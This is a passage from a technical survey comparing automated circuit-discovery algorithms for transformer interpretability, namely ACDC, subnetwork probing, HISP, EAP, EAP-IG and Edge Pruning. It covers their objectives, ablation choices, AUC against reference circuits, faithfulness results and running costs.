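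SP trains all mask values together, so it can account for components that back each other up, but the penalty favors dropping the backups. Either input of the OR gate is enough, and the penalty is lower for keeping one than for keeping both. In the toy transformer, SP kept one input and several components that had no role in the gate.

The effect of the penalty $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the objective. If KL divergence changes by tenths and logit difference by whole units, the same $\lambda$ will produce circuits of very different sizes. Conmy and colleagues used 32 values from 0.01 to 250 in their induction experiment, and each value required a new training run.

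### Edge Pruning

Edge Pruning learns a mask in much the same way, but puts it on edges. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, give each edge $u \to v$ its own value $z_{uv}$ between 0 and 1, so that the input of $v$ becomes

$$\text{input}_v = \sum_{u \to v} \big( z_{uv}\, a_u + (1 - z_{uv})\, a'_u \big)$$

Here $a_u$ is the output of $u$ in the partly masked run, and $a'_u$ is its stored output on the corrupted prompt. Setting every mask value to 1 gives the full model, and setting every value to 0 gives the model on the corrupted prompt. They used zero ablation for models they had compiled from a known program.

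Masking edges takes more memory than masking components. An ordinary transformer only has to store the residual stream, but with edge masks each component needs its own mixture of all the earlier outputs. Edge Pruning therefore keeps those outputs in a list and computes a separate sum for each component.

The training loss is the KL divergence plus a term that pulls the circuit towards a chosen size. If $s$ is the current sparsity, meaning the share of edges removed, and $t$ is the target, that term is

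$$\mathcal{L}_s = \lambda_1 (t - s) + \lambda_2 (t - s)^2$$

Edge Pruning adjusts the mask by gradient descent to lower the total loss and raises $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ by gradient ascent, so the penalty grows as long as the circuit misses its target sparsity. Runs end slightly below the target, so Bhaskar and colleagues sometimes set $t$ above 1, a sparsity no circuit can reach. SP fixes $\lambda$ and sets no target for circuit size. Changing the objective should therefore affect circuit size less in Edge Pruning than in SP.

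Edge masks alone had trouble reaching high sparsity, so Bhaskar and colleagues added a mask value $z_u$ for each component and multiplied it by the mask value $z_{uv}$ of each outgoing edge. Lowering $z_u$ weakens all of the component's outgoing edges together, which lets training remove unimportant components quickly.

After training, Bhaskar and colleagues round each mask value to 0 or 1 to get a circuit. They choose the rounding threshold so that the share of values rounded up to 1 equals the average mask value at the end of training. The threshold usually fell between 0.2 and 0.8. As with SP, the rounded circuit differs slightly from the network used to compute the KL loss.

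Edge Pruning searches the same set of circuits as ACDC and uses the same default objective and ablation, so comparing them can come close to testing the search method alone. EAP uses the same edges and corrupted prompts, but it shares the KL objective only when integrated gradients are added. SP and HISP can use the same objective and ablation as ACDC, with the caveat about HISP's gradients, but they can only choose whole components, which puts them at a disadvantage when a study scores edges, whichever output measure it uses.

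### Defaults and running costs

Bhaskar and colleagues timed three of the algorithms on IOI in GPT-2 small, using one H100 GPU. With 200 prompts, ACDC took 5.2 hours, Edge Pruning 46 minutes and EAP 21 seconds. With 100,000 prompts, EAP took 3.4 hours because it has to process every prompt, while Edge Pruning took only 51 minutes because it always trained for 3,000 steps of 32 prompts each. A single EAP run gives circuits of every size, whereas the other two algorithms need a new run for each size. Edge Pruning can also handle much larger models, though each run on CodeLlama-13B took about 35 hours on 32 H100s.

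The table gives the settings that the original studies used by default, except that SP and HISP appear in their adapted 2023 form.

| Algorithm | Unit | Default objective | Default ablation | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACDC | Edge | KL divergence | Corrupted prompt | About one forward pass per edge, for each threshold |
| SP | Node | KL divergence (originally the loss on labelled data) | Corrupted prompt (originally zero) | One training run for each penalty strength |
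| HISP | Node | Any chosen metric (originally the training loss) | Corrupted prompt (originally zero) | Two forward passes and one backward pass, for all sizes |
| EAP | Edge | Task metric | Corrupted prompt | Two forward passes and one backward pass, for all sizes |
| EAP-IG | Edge | Task metric or KL divergence | Corrupted prompt | About five times EAP, for all sizes |
| Edge Pruning | Edge | KL divergence | Corrupted prompt (zero for compiled models) | One training run for each target size |

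## The 2023 ACDC study: three algorithms in four settings

When Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC, they compared it with SP and HISP in four settings. In each setting, all three algorithms used the same objective, either KL divergence or the task metric, and the same ablation, which replaced removed activations with either their values on the corrupted prompt or zeros. ACDC had the highest average score with KL divergence and corrupted activations, but not in any of the other three settings.

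Conmy and colleagues scored each algorithm by its AUC against the reference circuits for Docstring, Greater-Than and IOI. Each ACDC threshold or SP penalty strength gives one circuit, and so one point on the curve of true positives against false positives. HISP gives a point for every number of components it could keep, up to 444 in GPT-2 small if each head's query, key and value count separately. Conmy and colleagues joined neighbouring points pessimistically, assuming that all the extra wrong edges come in before any of the extra right ones. The curve between two points therefore goes across and then up instead of rising in a straight line.

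This rule can lower a score a lot. Suppose an algorithm's only useful circuit contains half of the reference edges and 1% of the others. Joining the points with straight lines would give an AUC of 0.745, while the pessimistic curve gives 0.495. A score below 0.5 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that an algorithm did worse than chance. The rule probably also favours HISP somewhat, because HISP's many points leave smaller gaps.

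### Changing the objective

The table gives the edge-level AUCs with corrupted activations.

| Task | Objective | ACDC | SP | HISP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Docstring | KL divergence | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
| Docstring | Logit difference | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.821 |
| Greater-Than | KL divergence | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| Greater-Than | Probability difference | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 |
| IOI | KL divergence | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
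| IOI | Logit difference | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |

On IOI, changing only the objective from KL divergence to logit difference reverses the ranking from ACDC, SP, HISP to HISP, SP, ACDC. On Docstring, the same change leaves the ranking intact and moves no score by more than 0.016. Only these two tasks allow a strict comparison of the two objectives. On Greater-Than, ACDC drops from first to last, but the change there is from KL divergence to probability difference.

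Most of the change comes from ACDC, which loses 0.280 on IOI and 0.392 on Greater-Than. SP loses 0.116 on IOI and hardly changes on the other tasks. HISP gains a little on every task, at most 0.047. It comes first on IOI mainly because ACDC and SP get worse.

Averaged over the three tasks, the KL scores are 0.90 for ACDC, 0.86 for SP and 0.76 for HISP. With the task metric, SP leads with 0.82, followed by HISP with 0.79 and ACDC with 0.67. Leaving out Greater-Than puts HISP first on the task metric with 0.83, ahead of SP with 0.82, and brings ACDC much closer, at 0.78. The tables have no error bars, so it is unclear how large a gap must be to reappear in a rerun. The comparison did not include EAP, for which Syed and colleagues later reported a higher average AUC than for the existing methods.

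Since scoring on edges puts SP and HISP at a disadvantage, Conmy and colleagues also computed AUCs for components. With KL divergence and corrupted activations, the averages are 0.91 for ACDC, 0.87 for SP and 0.73 for HISP. The order is the same as on edges, and HISP does slightly worse, so scoring on edges doesn't explain ACDC's lead in this setting.

The choice between scoring edges and scoring components matters far more for ACDC's worst result. On Greater-Than with probability difference, its AUC is 0.461 for edges but above 0.7 for components. ACDC seems to have found many of the right components while missing many of the edges between them. One of the paper's headline results used the same objective. At a threshold of 0.01585, ACDC kept 68 edges, which covered all five component types in the hand-found circuit. All 68 were in the reference, but the reference has 262 edges, so the run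 found only 26% of them. If the larger circuits ACDC found also missed much of the reference, the pessimistic curve would give a low AUC even though ACDC rarely picked a wrong edge.

### Over-optimization and negative heads

ACDC falls on IOI partly because its deletion rule lets a search on logit difference end with a circuit that does the task better than the full model. Conmy and colleagues saw this with the task metrics, especially for ACDC, and concluded that the algorithms were leaving out parts of the model that suppress the behaviour.

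The clearest examples are two heads in the IOI circuit that lower the logit of the correct name, 10.7 and 11.10 (layer 10, head 7 and layer 11, head 10). ACDC didn't recover them at any threshold when its objective was logit difference.

KL divergence helps ACDC find the negative heads, but only at a threshold low enough to include many other components. At a threshold of 0.0575, ACDC found nine heads, all among the 26 in the published circuit, but neither negative head. Both appeared only when Conmy and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.00398. At that threshold, the circuit had 443 edges and included heads that are not in the published circuit, such as 9.2 and 11.11.

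Negative heads probably do not fully explain the lower AUC. Two heads out of 26 would need far more than their share of the edges to lower it by 0.28. The version of ACDC that keeps any edge with a large effect in either direction should recover the negative heads, but it did even worse on IOI. The paper does not identify what else lowered ACDC's AUC.

### Changing the ablation

Conmy and colleagues repeated all of this with zeros in place of corrupted activations. The averages over the same three tasks are:

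| Objective | Replacement value | ACDC | SP | HISP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KL divergence | Corrupted prompt | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Task metric | Corrupted prompt | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| KL divergence | Zeros | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Task metric | Zeros | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.79 |

With zero ablation, HISP has the highest AUC under both objectives. SP's AUC drops the most, falling by more than half under KL divergence. ACDC's AUC falls by 0.18 under KL divergence but by only 0.05 under the task metric, where it was already low.

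HISP's averages stay the same to two decimal places, which is suspicious. A component can have a large output that barely differs between the clean and corrupted prompts, so HISP's formulas for the two ablations should rank components differently.

The paper doesn't explain the match. Neither does the documentation of *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, the code that Conmy and colleagues released with it, though the documentation names the script used for the HISP runs. The same runs may simply have ended up in both tables. Until someone reruns HISP with zero ablation, its two first places with zero ablation are weak evidence. Of the other two algorithms, ACDC beats SP in both zero-ablation settings, and SP beats ACDC only with the task metric and corrupted activations.

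Even ACDC's lead over SP under zero ablation depends on the version of the paper. In an earlier version, SP has the highest zero-ablation AUC, averaged over the three tasks, under both objectives. Under KL divergence the averages are 0.43 for SP, 0.36 for ACDC and 0.23 for HISP, and under the task metric they are 0.60, 0.46 and 0.23. HISP's averages in the earlier version are close to one minus those in the later version. Reversing a ranking turns its AUC into roughly one minus itself, so the earlier version may have sorted HISP's components in the wrong order. That wouldn't explain why the averages for SP and ACDC also changed.

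*Automatic Circuit Discovery*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Prakash (2024), still uses the older figures. It gives average AUCs of 0.596 for ACDC and 0.692 for SP, and describes ACDC's results as relatively poor. These averages cover five tasks, two of which use small tracr models compiled from known programs. In the later tables, the same five tasks average 0.72 for ACDC, 0.71 for HISP and 0.66 for SP, so the ranking of ACDC and SP depends on which version of the study is cited.

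Conmy and colleagues concluded that zero ablation is misleading and that researchers should generally avoid it. For example, in a Docstring run with logit difference as the objective and a threshold of 0.067, ACDC kept 177 edges with zero ablation, compared with 98 with corrupted activations. The KL divergence rose from 0.67 to 3.35, and the logit difference fell from 0.32 to −2.895. If Conmy and colleagues also used zero ablation to score this circuit, however, the worse results may come partly from the scoring rather than the search.

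The low AUCs with zeros may also reflect a mismatch with the reference circuits, which all came from experiments that replaced signals with averages or with values from other prompts. A search that replaces signals with zeros needs extra edges to carry the information that every prompt shares, and those edges count as mistakes in the AUC. Miller and colleagues found the opposite mismatch on the tracr models, where the reference circuits are based on zeros and ACDC scores a perfect 1 when it uses zeros.

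### How good are the reference circuits?

A higher AUC indicates a better algorithm only if the reference circuit is correct, and Conmy and colleagues had to make several decisions to convert the published descriptions into lists of edges.

For IOI, Conmy and colleagues connected every head in one group to every head in the next, and added all the connections between those heads and the MLPs. For Greater-Than, the published circuit includes all connections from earlier layers into the queries of certain middle-layer heads. These would have made up more than half of the reference edges, so the team included only the ones from early MLPs. A different decision would have changed every Greater-Than score in the table, though not necessarily the order of the algorithms.

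"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" also measures how well each reference circuit reproduces the model. On 50 prompts, the IOI reference has a logit difference of 3.24, against 4.11 for the model, and a KL divergence of 0.44. The Greater-Than reference is better, with a probability difference of 72% against the model's 84% and a KL divergence of 0.078. The Docstring reference is by far the worst, with a negative logit difference. Yet ACDC and SP get their highest AUCs on Docstring under either objective, so an algorithm can evidently agree almost perfectly with a reference circuit that doesn't do the task.

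Miller and colleagues traced part of the problem to how the original researchers tested their circuits. For IOI, those researchers ablated whole heads outside the circuit. This left many connections between heads inside the circuit intact, so the circuit they tested included connections that weren't in their diagram.

The Docstring researchers had also ablated whole heads and reported that their circuit picked the right argument on 58% of prompts, slightly more often than the full model. Miller and colleagues got a very different result with edge ablation, and the score fell sharply when they also restricted each edge to the token positions that the circuit specifies. Conmy and colleagues did not separate token positions, so their version of the Docstring circuit cannot show that one head does different jobs at two positions.

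All this makes small gaps in AUC hard to interpret. ACDC's lead of 0.046 over SP on IOI, for example, could easily come from choices about which edges belong in the reference. A fall from 0.869 to 0.589 is much harder to attribute to those choices, because both scores are for the same algorithm on the same task, measured against the same reference.

### Two comparisons without AUC

Conmy and colleagues also ran an experiment that needs no reference circuit. They used the induction task and a model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs, whose graph has only 305 edges. The data were 40 sequences of 300 tokens from ordinary web text, each containing a pair of tokens that occurs twice. During the search, they measured KL divergence only on the model's predictions of the second token when a pair reappears. They compared the finished circuits by plotting each one's loss on the task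 (the negative log probability of the correct token) against its number of edges, up to 120.

On induction, ACDC did best with both zeros and corrupted activations as replacement values. With corrupted activations, its advantage was slight and began at about 20 edges. Above that size, ACDC found every circuit on the Pareto frontier of size and loss. The two replacement values also led to similar circuits. At one threshold, ACDC found the same three important heads with both. The ranking on induction therefore doesn't depend on the ablation the way the AUC rankings seem to.

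Conmy and colleagues chose ACDC's head order to suit this task. They also counted every edge between the components that SP and HISP kept, even edges that do nothing. Both choices favoured ACDC and may partly explain its slight lead.

"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" then tests the algorithms on a "reset" copy of the model, with the attention weights shuffled among the heads. Shuffling destroys the model's ability to do induction, so there should be no induction circuit to find, but it preserves properties such as the typical size of the activations. HISP and SP still improved their scores on the reset model when activations were replaced with zeros, and SP did so to some extent with corrupted activations. The algorithms always scored much better on the trained model, so they were not simply inventing circuits. But the results suggest that SP and HISP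 are more prone than ACDC to finding structure that isn't there, and that using zeros makes this worse.

The other comparison is between KL divergence and logit difference as ACDC's objective on Docstring. The logit difference run produced the 98-edge circuit, and the KL divergence runs produced the 258-edge and 34-edge circuits. The 98-edge circuit is 79% smaller than the circuit made up of the hand-found heads and all their connections, and it scores better on both measures.

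The three circuits differ too much in size to show which objective is better, but they do show that maximising logit difference doesn't always lead to over-optimization. The circuit that ACDC found by maximising logit difference has a lower logit difference than the full model, and the one with a higher logit difference than the model is the 258-edge circuit from a KL run. This fits the AUC table, where the objective made almost no difference on Docstring.

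### KL divergence or logit difference as the default

Conmy and colleagues recommend that more researchers use KL divergence, partly because it works for any task where a model predicts the next token and doesn't require choosing a wrong answer to compare with the right one. Their other reasons are that, when they ran ACDC, maximising logit difference left out the negative heads, and trying to match the model's own logit difference made the search unstable.

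*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* also points out that KL divergence recovered circuits that others had found using different metrics. This is strong evidence for KL divergence because ACDC matched the IOI circuit better with it than with logit difference, even though Wang and colleagues had used logit difference to find that circuit.

The AUCs support this recommendation for ACDC. They support it much less for the other algorithms, at least with corrupted activations. SP did clearly better with KL divergence only on IOI, and HISP did slightly better with the task metric on all three tasks. (HISP's KL scores are hard to trust anyway, since its gradient should be zero in the unablated model.)

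In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda argue for logit difference because each component of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, and the logits are close to a linear function of the total. A component that raises the logit for "Mary" by one relative to "John" therefore adds about one to the logit difference, regardless of what the other components contribute. By contrast, adding 2 to a logit might raise a probability by one percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

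KL divergence has a similar problem, because equal changes in a logit can change it by different amounts. In the three-token example, where the full model's logits are 3, 0 and 2, lowering the correct answer's logit from 3 to 2 raises KL divergence by 0.115, and lowering it from 2 to 1 raises it by another 0.354, although the logit difference falls by one each time. ACDC tests each edge in a network from which it has already removed other edges, so it might delete an edge early in the search and later keep another that has the same effect on the logits.

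Heimersheim and Nanda acknowledge that logit difference has weaknesses. On a corrupted prompt, the model often strongly favours the wrong answer, so an intervention that just breaks the model, making its guesses more uniform, raises the logit difference and looks like an improvement. They also call negative components an unsolved problem, because a circuit with half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones can appear to recover the whole behaviour.

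On this evidence, KL divergence is the safer default for ACDC, because logit difference doesn't penalize a circuit for overshooting the full model, and ACDC relies on its metric for every edge it tests. The case against logit difference is weaker for methods that score each component once in the intact model, because they don't build up a circuit that can overshoot. Conmy and colleagues write that results varied too much between tasks for general conclusions about the best method.

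Heimersheim and Nanda suggest calculating several metrics and comparing them. This takes almost no extra computation once the model has run, so it is easy to do when scoring a finished circuit. Trying a second objective in ACDC, however, means running the whole search again.

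## EAP and EAP-IG against ACDC and each other

EAP takes seconds where ACDC takes hours, so it would be useful even if its circuits were slightly worse. Syed and colleagues, who introduced EAP, reported that its circuits matched the reference circuits better than ACDC's did. The following year, in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna and colleagues showed that an EAP circuit can contain nearly all the components of a reference circuit and still fail entirely to reproduce the behaviour, and that EAP-IG often does better. Both studies used the task metric for plain EAP, because KL divergence gives it no gradient, but sometimes used KL divergence for the algorithms it was compared with. Some of the published gaps therefore reflect differences in objective as well as in algorithm.

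### EAP against ACDC

Syed and colleagues compared EAP using the task metric, ACDC using the task metric, and ACDC using KL divergence. They ran all three on IOI, Docstring and Greater-Than, and scored them by AUC against the hand-found circuits.

EAP had the highest AUC on two of the three tasks. ACDC with KL divergence beat it on the third, which appears to be Docstring. ACDC scored close to 1 on Docstring in the original ACDC study, so EAP had little room to improve on it.

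Only the comparison with ACDC run on the task metric uses the same objective for both algorithms. EAP beat ACDC under both objectives on two tasks, so the choice of objective doesn't fully explain ACDC's losses there. On the third task, the run that beat EAP differed from it in both algorithm and objective. If that task is Docstring, the objective probably mattered little, because changing it barely affected ACDC's AUC on Docstring in the original study.

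Ranking edges by the absolute value of their scores probably helped EAP on IOI, because it keeps the negative heads that ACDC deletes when it maximises logit difference. In Syed and colleagues' results, edges from the heads that promote the correct name had mostly negative scores, and edges from the negative heads had mostly positive ones. EAP ranks both kinds highly, and the reference circuit contains both. Only six edges outside the reference circuit had scores beyond ±0.25.

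Part of EAP's lead over ACDC with logit difference therefore probably comes from taking the absolute value of each edge's score, not from using gradients. This can't explain the whole lead, though, because ACDC did even worse on IOI when Conmy and colleagues made it judge edges by absolute effect.

### Does EAP beat every earlier method?

Syed and colleagues concluded that EAP outperforms all previous methods, but they did not run SP or HISP. They reasoned that ACDC had already outperformed both, and that EAP recovered circuits about as well as ACDC or better, with much less computation.

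ACDC beat SP and HISP only when the objective was KL divergence. With the task metric, which EAP uses, SP and HISP both scored higher than ACDC on IOI and Greater-Than. So if EAP beats ACDC with the task metric on those tasks, that doesn't show it would also beat SP or HISP.

The runs with KL divergence support part of the argument. In the original study with corrupted activations, ACDC with KL divergence had a higher AUC on each task than SP or HISP had under either objective. EAP beat ACDC on two tasks in the new runs, so it should beat SP and HISP on those tasks too. This assumes that ACDC scored about as well in the new runs as in the old ones, where its lead over the next best method was only 0.033 on IOI and 0.041 on Greater-Than. EAP lost to ACDC on the remaining task, so the claim can only be true on average, which is how the paper's abstract states it.

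A new run of HISP would have been especially useful for measuring how much EAP gains by scoring edges, because HISP applies nearly the same formula to whole components.

### How accurate are EAP's estimates?

On Docstring, Syed and colleagues compared EAP's scores with the measured effects of ablating the same edges. The match was weak ($R^2 = 0.27$). The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, which they took to mean that EAP makes edges look about twice as important as they are.

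The slope alone doesn't support this. In an ordinary regression, the slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two variables' standard deviations. An $R^2$ of 0.27 means a correlation of about 0.52, so the ratio is 0.531/0.52, or about 1.02. The estimated and measured effects are therefore about equally spread out, and predicting either one from the other would give a slope of about a half. Random error in EAP's scores would be enough to produce a slope that low.

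There is better evidence of overestimation for a few individual edges. Syed and colleagues took some of the worst outliers and moved each edge's signal gradually from its clean value to its corrupted one. The effect on the logit difference levelled off, so extrapolating in a straight line from the clean value overestimated it. In the further cases they examined, the edges all came from the embeddings. They suspect that a weighted average of two prompts' embeddings is an abnormal input for the model. EAP-IG feeds the model such averages, so it might have the same problem.

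EAP can recover circuits well despite such poor estimates because AUC depends only on whether the edges in the reference rank above the others. An algorithm can therefore get a high AUC even if it misjudges the size of every effect.

Syed and colleagues also ran EAP first and then ACDC on the smaller graph that remained. On Docstring, this combination balanced true and false positives better than EAP alone, and they recommend it for future work. However, they varied the two algorithms' thresholds independently, which gave them many more circuits to choose from. The gain may also have come from using ACDC, if ACDC is the stronger algorithm on Docstring anyway. The practical case for the combination is stronger, because EAP removes most of the edges that ACDC would otherwise have to test.

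### Later AUC comparisons

Later studies put the algorithms in different orders. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *PAHQ*, speed up ACDC by running most of the model at low numerical precision while keeping high precision for the component under test. They report these AUCs for ordinary ACDC and EAP as baselines:

| Task | Objective | ACDC | EAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IOI | KL divergence | 0.98 | 0.71 |
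| IOI | Logit difference | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Docstring | KL divergence | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Docstring | Logit difference | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Greater-Than | KL divergence | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Greater-Than | Probability difference | 0.87 | 0.89 |

ACDC leads everywhere except on Greater-Than with probability difference. Switching to that objective reverses the order on the task, but EAP leads by only 0.02. On IOI and Docstring, switching from KL divergence to logit difference changes no score by more than 0.01.

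EAP's results with KL divergence are hard to interpret because the standard formula gives every edge a score of zero. An AUC of 0.71 presumably comes from either a modified gradient or rounding errors.

ACDC's AUC of 0.97 on IOI with logit difference is also surprising, because Conmy and colleagues got 0.589 for the same algorithm, task and objective. The 0.38 difference is larger than any gap between ACDC and EAP in the table. *PAHQ* defines an edge's importance as the absolute change in the objective, which isn't ACDC's original rule. This doesn't readily explain the higher score, because Conmy and colleagues found that a rule of this kind made results on IOI worse. Whatever the cause, AUCs from different studies can't be compared with each other.

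*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) scored components instead of edges and found that ACDC often took hours without reaching a better AUC than the other methods. Its new method was slightly ahead of EAP on IOI and Greater-Than. The study left out EAP-IG on the grounds that it performs about as well as EAP on the same tasks, citing Hanna and colleagues. Their results support that claim much better for IOI than for Greater-Than.

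### EAP against EAP-IG on six tasks

Hanna and colleagues judged circuits by their faithfulness on six tasks in GPT-2 small, including IOI and Greater-Than. In Gender-Bias, the model is given a prompt such as "The nurse said that", and the metric is how strongly it prefers "she" to "he", or the reverse for professions stereotyped as male. In Capital-Country, it has to complete prompts such as "Tirana, the capital of". Subject-verb agreement (SVA) requires a plural verb after "The keys on the cabinet", and Hypernymy requires a broader category, such as "gems" after "diamonds, and other".

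For each task, they scored every edge with EAP and EAP-IG and built circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges, going up to 2,000 if none of those was faithful. They wanted circuits with 1–2% of the model's edges that recover at least 85% of its performance. They also scored edges by ablating each one separately and measuring the change, which EAP and EAP-IG estimate. They did not run ACDC.

When EAP and EAP-IG both used the task metric as the objective, they also had the same corrupted prompts, greedy procedure for building circuits and evaluation, so any gap between them should come from how they compute gradients. EAP-IG matched or beat EAP on every task.

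Hanna and colleagues used the normalised faithfulness score $\Phi$ defined earlier. The fifth column of the table gives $\Phi$ for a circuit that scores right and wrong answers equally.

| Task | Metric | Full model | Corrupted prompts | Faithfulness with no preference | EAP-IG's lead over EAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IOI | Logit difference | 3.80 | 0.03 | −0.01 | None clear |
| Gender-Bias | Logit difference | 0.88 | −3.22 | 0.79 | None clear |
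| Capital-Country | Logit difference | 6.12 | −6.72 | 0.52 | At least 0.2 at every size |
| Greater-Than | Probability difference | 0.81 | −0.46 | 0.36 | About 0.1 in small circuits |
| SVA | Probability difference | 0.16 | −0.16 | 0.50 | Large |
| Hypernymy | Probability difference | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.25 | Large, and grows with size |

The same score means very different things on different tasks. EAP and EAP-IG both exceed 0.8 on Gender-Bias and level off at 0.6 on IOI. On Gender-Bias, a circuit that scores 0.8 has a logit difference of 0.06, compared with 0.88 for the full model, so it has lost nearly all of the bias it is supposed to explain. On IOI, a circuit that scores 0.6 keeps about 60% of the model's logit difference. Comparing two algorithms on the same task is still fair, because both scores use the same scale.

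EAP's worst failure was on SVA, where its circuits were completely unfaithful until they reached 1,000 edges. EAP gave a low score to an edge the model needs for this task, the one from the embeddings to the first MLP. Many of the heads it selected had no incoming edges, so the clean-up step removed them. This step deleted every edge in EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges and left 807 edges in its circuit of 1,000, compared with 916 for EAP-IG.

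Measuring each edge's effect directly, instead of approximating it, didn't always produce better circuits. It did on IOI, where the measured effects on logit difference quickly led to circuits with a faithfulness above 0.8. On Gender-Bias it helped only in circuits of up to 500 edges, and on Greater-Than and Capital-Country it had no clear advantage over EAP-IG. An edge's effect on its own may not reliably predict what happens once hundreds of other edges are removed.

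EAP-IG outperforms EAP even though it isn't more accurate in every respect. Its scores correlated with the measured effects above 0.8 on every task, and EAP's correlation was always lower. But EAP's ranking of the full list of edges was closer to the measured ranking, and EAP-IG's was closer only for roughly the top 50. Those edges matter most to a small circuit, and most of the other 32,000 or so hardly matter at all.

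Hanna and colleagues repeated the comparison in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and Pythia-2.8B. EAP-IG again did better wherever there was a visible difference, although they used only 100 prompts per task and didn't test very small circuits. The total failure on SVA did not recur.

A ranking that includes EAP-IG also depends on which version the researchers ran. One version, in Miller and colleagues' software library, blends the clean and corrupted activations of all components at once. Hanna and colleagues' version beat it on every task except IOI.

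### KL divergence as the objective

Hanna and colleagues call the KL version of their method EAP-IG-KL, and they also used both objectives for the measured effects. EAP-IG and EAP-IG-KL differ only in their objective, but plain EAP and EAP-IG-KL differ in their algorithm too, and running plain EAP with KL divergence cannot separate the effects of these two differences.

On Hypernymy, EAP-IG-KL found a fully faithful circuit with 2,000 edges, while EAP's circuit of that size was only halfway to full faithfulness. Some of that gap may be due to KL divergence, but EAP-IG with the task metric also beat EAP by a wide margin, so integrated gradients must account for a good part of it.

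On Hypernymy, the EAP-IG-KL circuit even outperformed the circuits built from measured effects, although EAP-IG-KL only approximates those effects. Hanna and colleagues are wary of this result and point out that the circuit might perform well because it leaves out heads that work against the right answer.

On IOI, the objective did change the ranking. The circuits built from measured effects were much more faithful than those from EAP and EAP-IG when the objective was logit difference, but not when it was KL divergence. The ACDC study got far better results on IOI with KL divergence, but the two findings need not conflict, because the studies scored circuits differently. The ACDC study scored agreement with a reference circuit that includes the negative heads, while Hanna and colleagues scored the logit difference that the circuit preserves. Edges chosen for their effect on logit difference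 have an obvious advantage when circuits are scored on logit difference.

EAP-IG with KL divergence did well even though the task metric decided the scores. When Hanna and colleagues picked the smallest circuit with at least 85% faithfulness for each task, every one came from either the measured effects or EAP-IG with KL divergence, and none came from EAP-IG with the task metric.

Hanna and colleagues report no task on which changing EAP-IG's objective put plain EAP ahead. But they used only one evaluation metric per task, so we can't tell whether the ranking would hold if they had scored the finished circuits by KL divergence. They also took replacement values only from corrupted prompts. They expected mean ablation to give similar results but did not test it.

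### Overlap against faithfulness

Syed and colleagues had evaluated EAP only by its overlap with reference circuits. To test whether such overlap implies faithfulness, Hanna and colleagues took the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the manually identified IOI circuit. Its faithfulness was 0%, meaning it did no better than the full model does on corrupted prompts. The equivalent circuit for Greater-Than had a faithfulness of 51%.

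Whether the algorithm with more overlap is also more faithful depends on the task. On Greater-Than, EAP-IG was more faithful than EAP and overlapped more with the reference circuit, finding more of its components and edges and including fewer from outside it. On IOI, the two recovered edges about equally well and levelled off at the same faithfulness.

On SVA, overlap and faithfulness ranked EAP and EAP-IG in opposite orders. Hanna and colleagues compared each method's circuit with the one built from measured effects. At around 250 edges, EAP's circuit overlapped more with it than EAP-IG's did, but was far less faithful. The likely cause is again the missing edge from the embeddings to the first MLP. Leaving out that edge ruins the circuit but reduces the overlap by only one edge in 250, because overlap counts all edges equally.

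They found something similar when they ran circuits on tasks other than their own. Across pairs of tasks, the share of components that two circuits had in common correlated strongly (0.86) with how well one circuit did the other's task. Much of this correlation is expected, because nearly identical circuits should work on each other's tasks and unrelated ones should not. Overlap predicted performance poorly in the middle of the range. The Hypernymy and Capital-Country circuits had an overlap of 0.58 (shared components divided by all components in the two circuits combined, counting each once). The Hypernymy circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on Capital-Country, but the Capital-Country circuit reached only 0.2 on Hypernymy. Any symmetric measure gives the same value in both directions, so it could not predict both results.

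Low overlap doesn't imply low faithfulness either. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports 75 circuits that ACDC found for one copying task, using five Pythia models and prompts made of common or rare tokens. The circuits' edges differed even between repeated runs on the same kind of prompt, but circuits found with one kind of token worked about as well on the others. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared across most kinds of prompt recovered at least 99% of circuit performance on their own. An algorithm can therefore lose AUC for finding a different circuit that works as well as the reference circuit.

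This undermines AUC as a measure of which algorithm finds the circuits that best reproduce the model. AUC is still useful for checking whether an algorithm finds the negative heads, since leaving them out can raise a faithfulness score based on logit difference. Hanna and colleagues concede that faithfulness does not guarantee a complete circuit, and that testing completeness directly takes a lot of computation.

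### EAP-IG against ACDC

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also compares ACDC with EAP-IG. In its copying task, the input contains a sequence such as A B C D and later repeats A B C, and the model has to produce D. When EAP-IG was limited to the number of edges ACDC kept, its circuits retained 2–15% of the full model's accuracy in the four larger models, while ACDC's retained 79–99%.

This may be because ACDC tests every deletion and can stop before the circuit breaks, whereas EAP-IG removes thousands of edges at once without another check. ACDC also set the circuit size, and EAP-IG might have closed some of the gap with more edges.

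Accuracy is also a stricter test than logit difference. The correct token must have a higher logit than every other token in the vocabulary, so circuit A from the three-token example would get an accuracy of zero despite its perfect logit difference. Some of EAP-IG's circuits may have failed in the same way, in which case the gap would have been smaller if measured by logit difference.

The result also depends on how researchers run the finished circuit. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of any component the circuit uses, including connections the algorithm rejected. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. An increase that large could make a circuit that fails with only its selected edges look nearly as good as one that works.

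## Edge Pruning against ACDC and EAP

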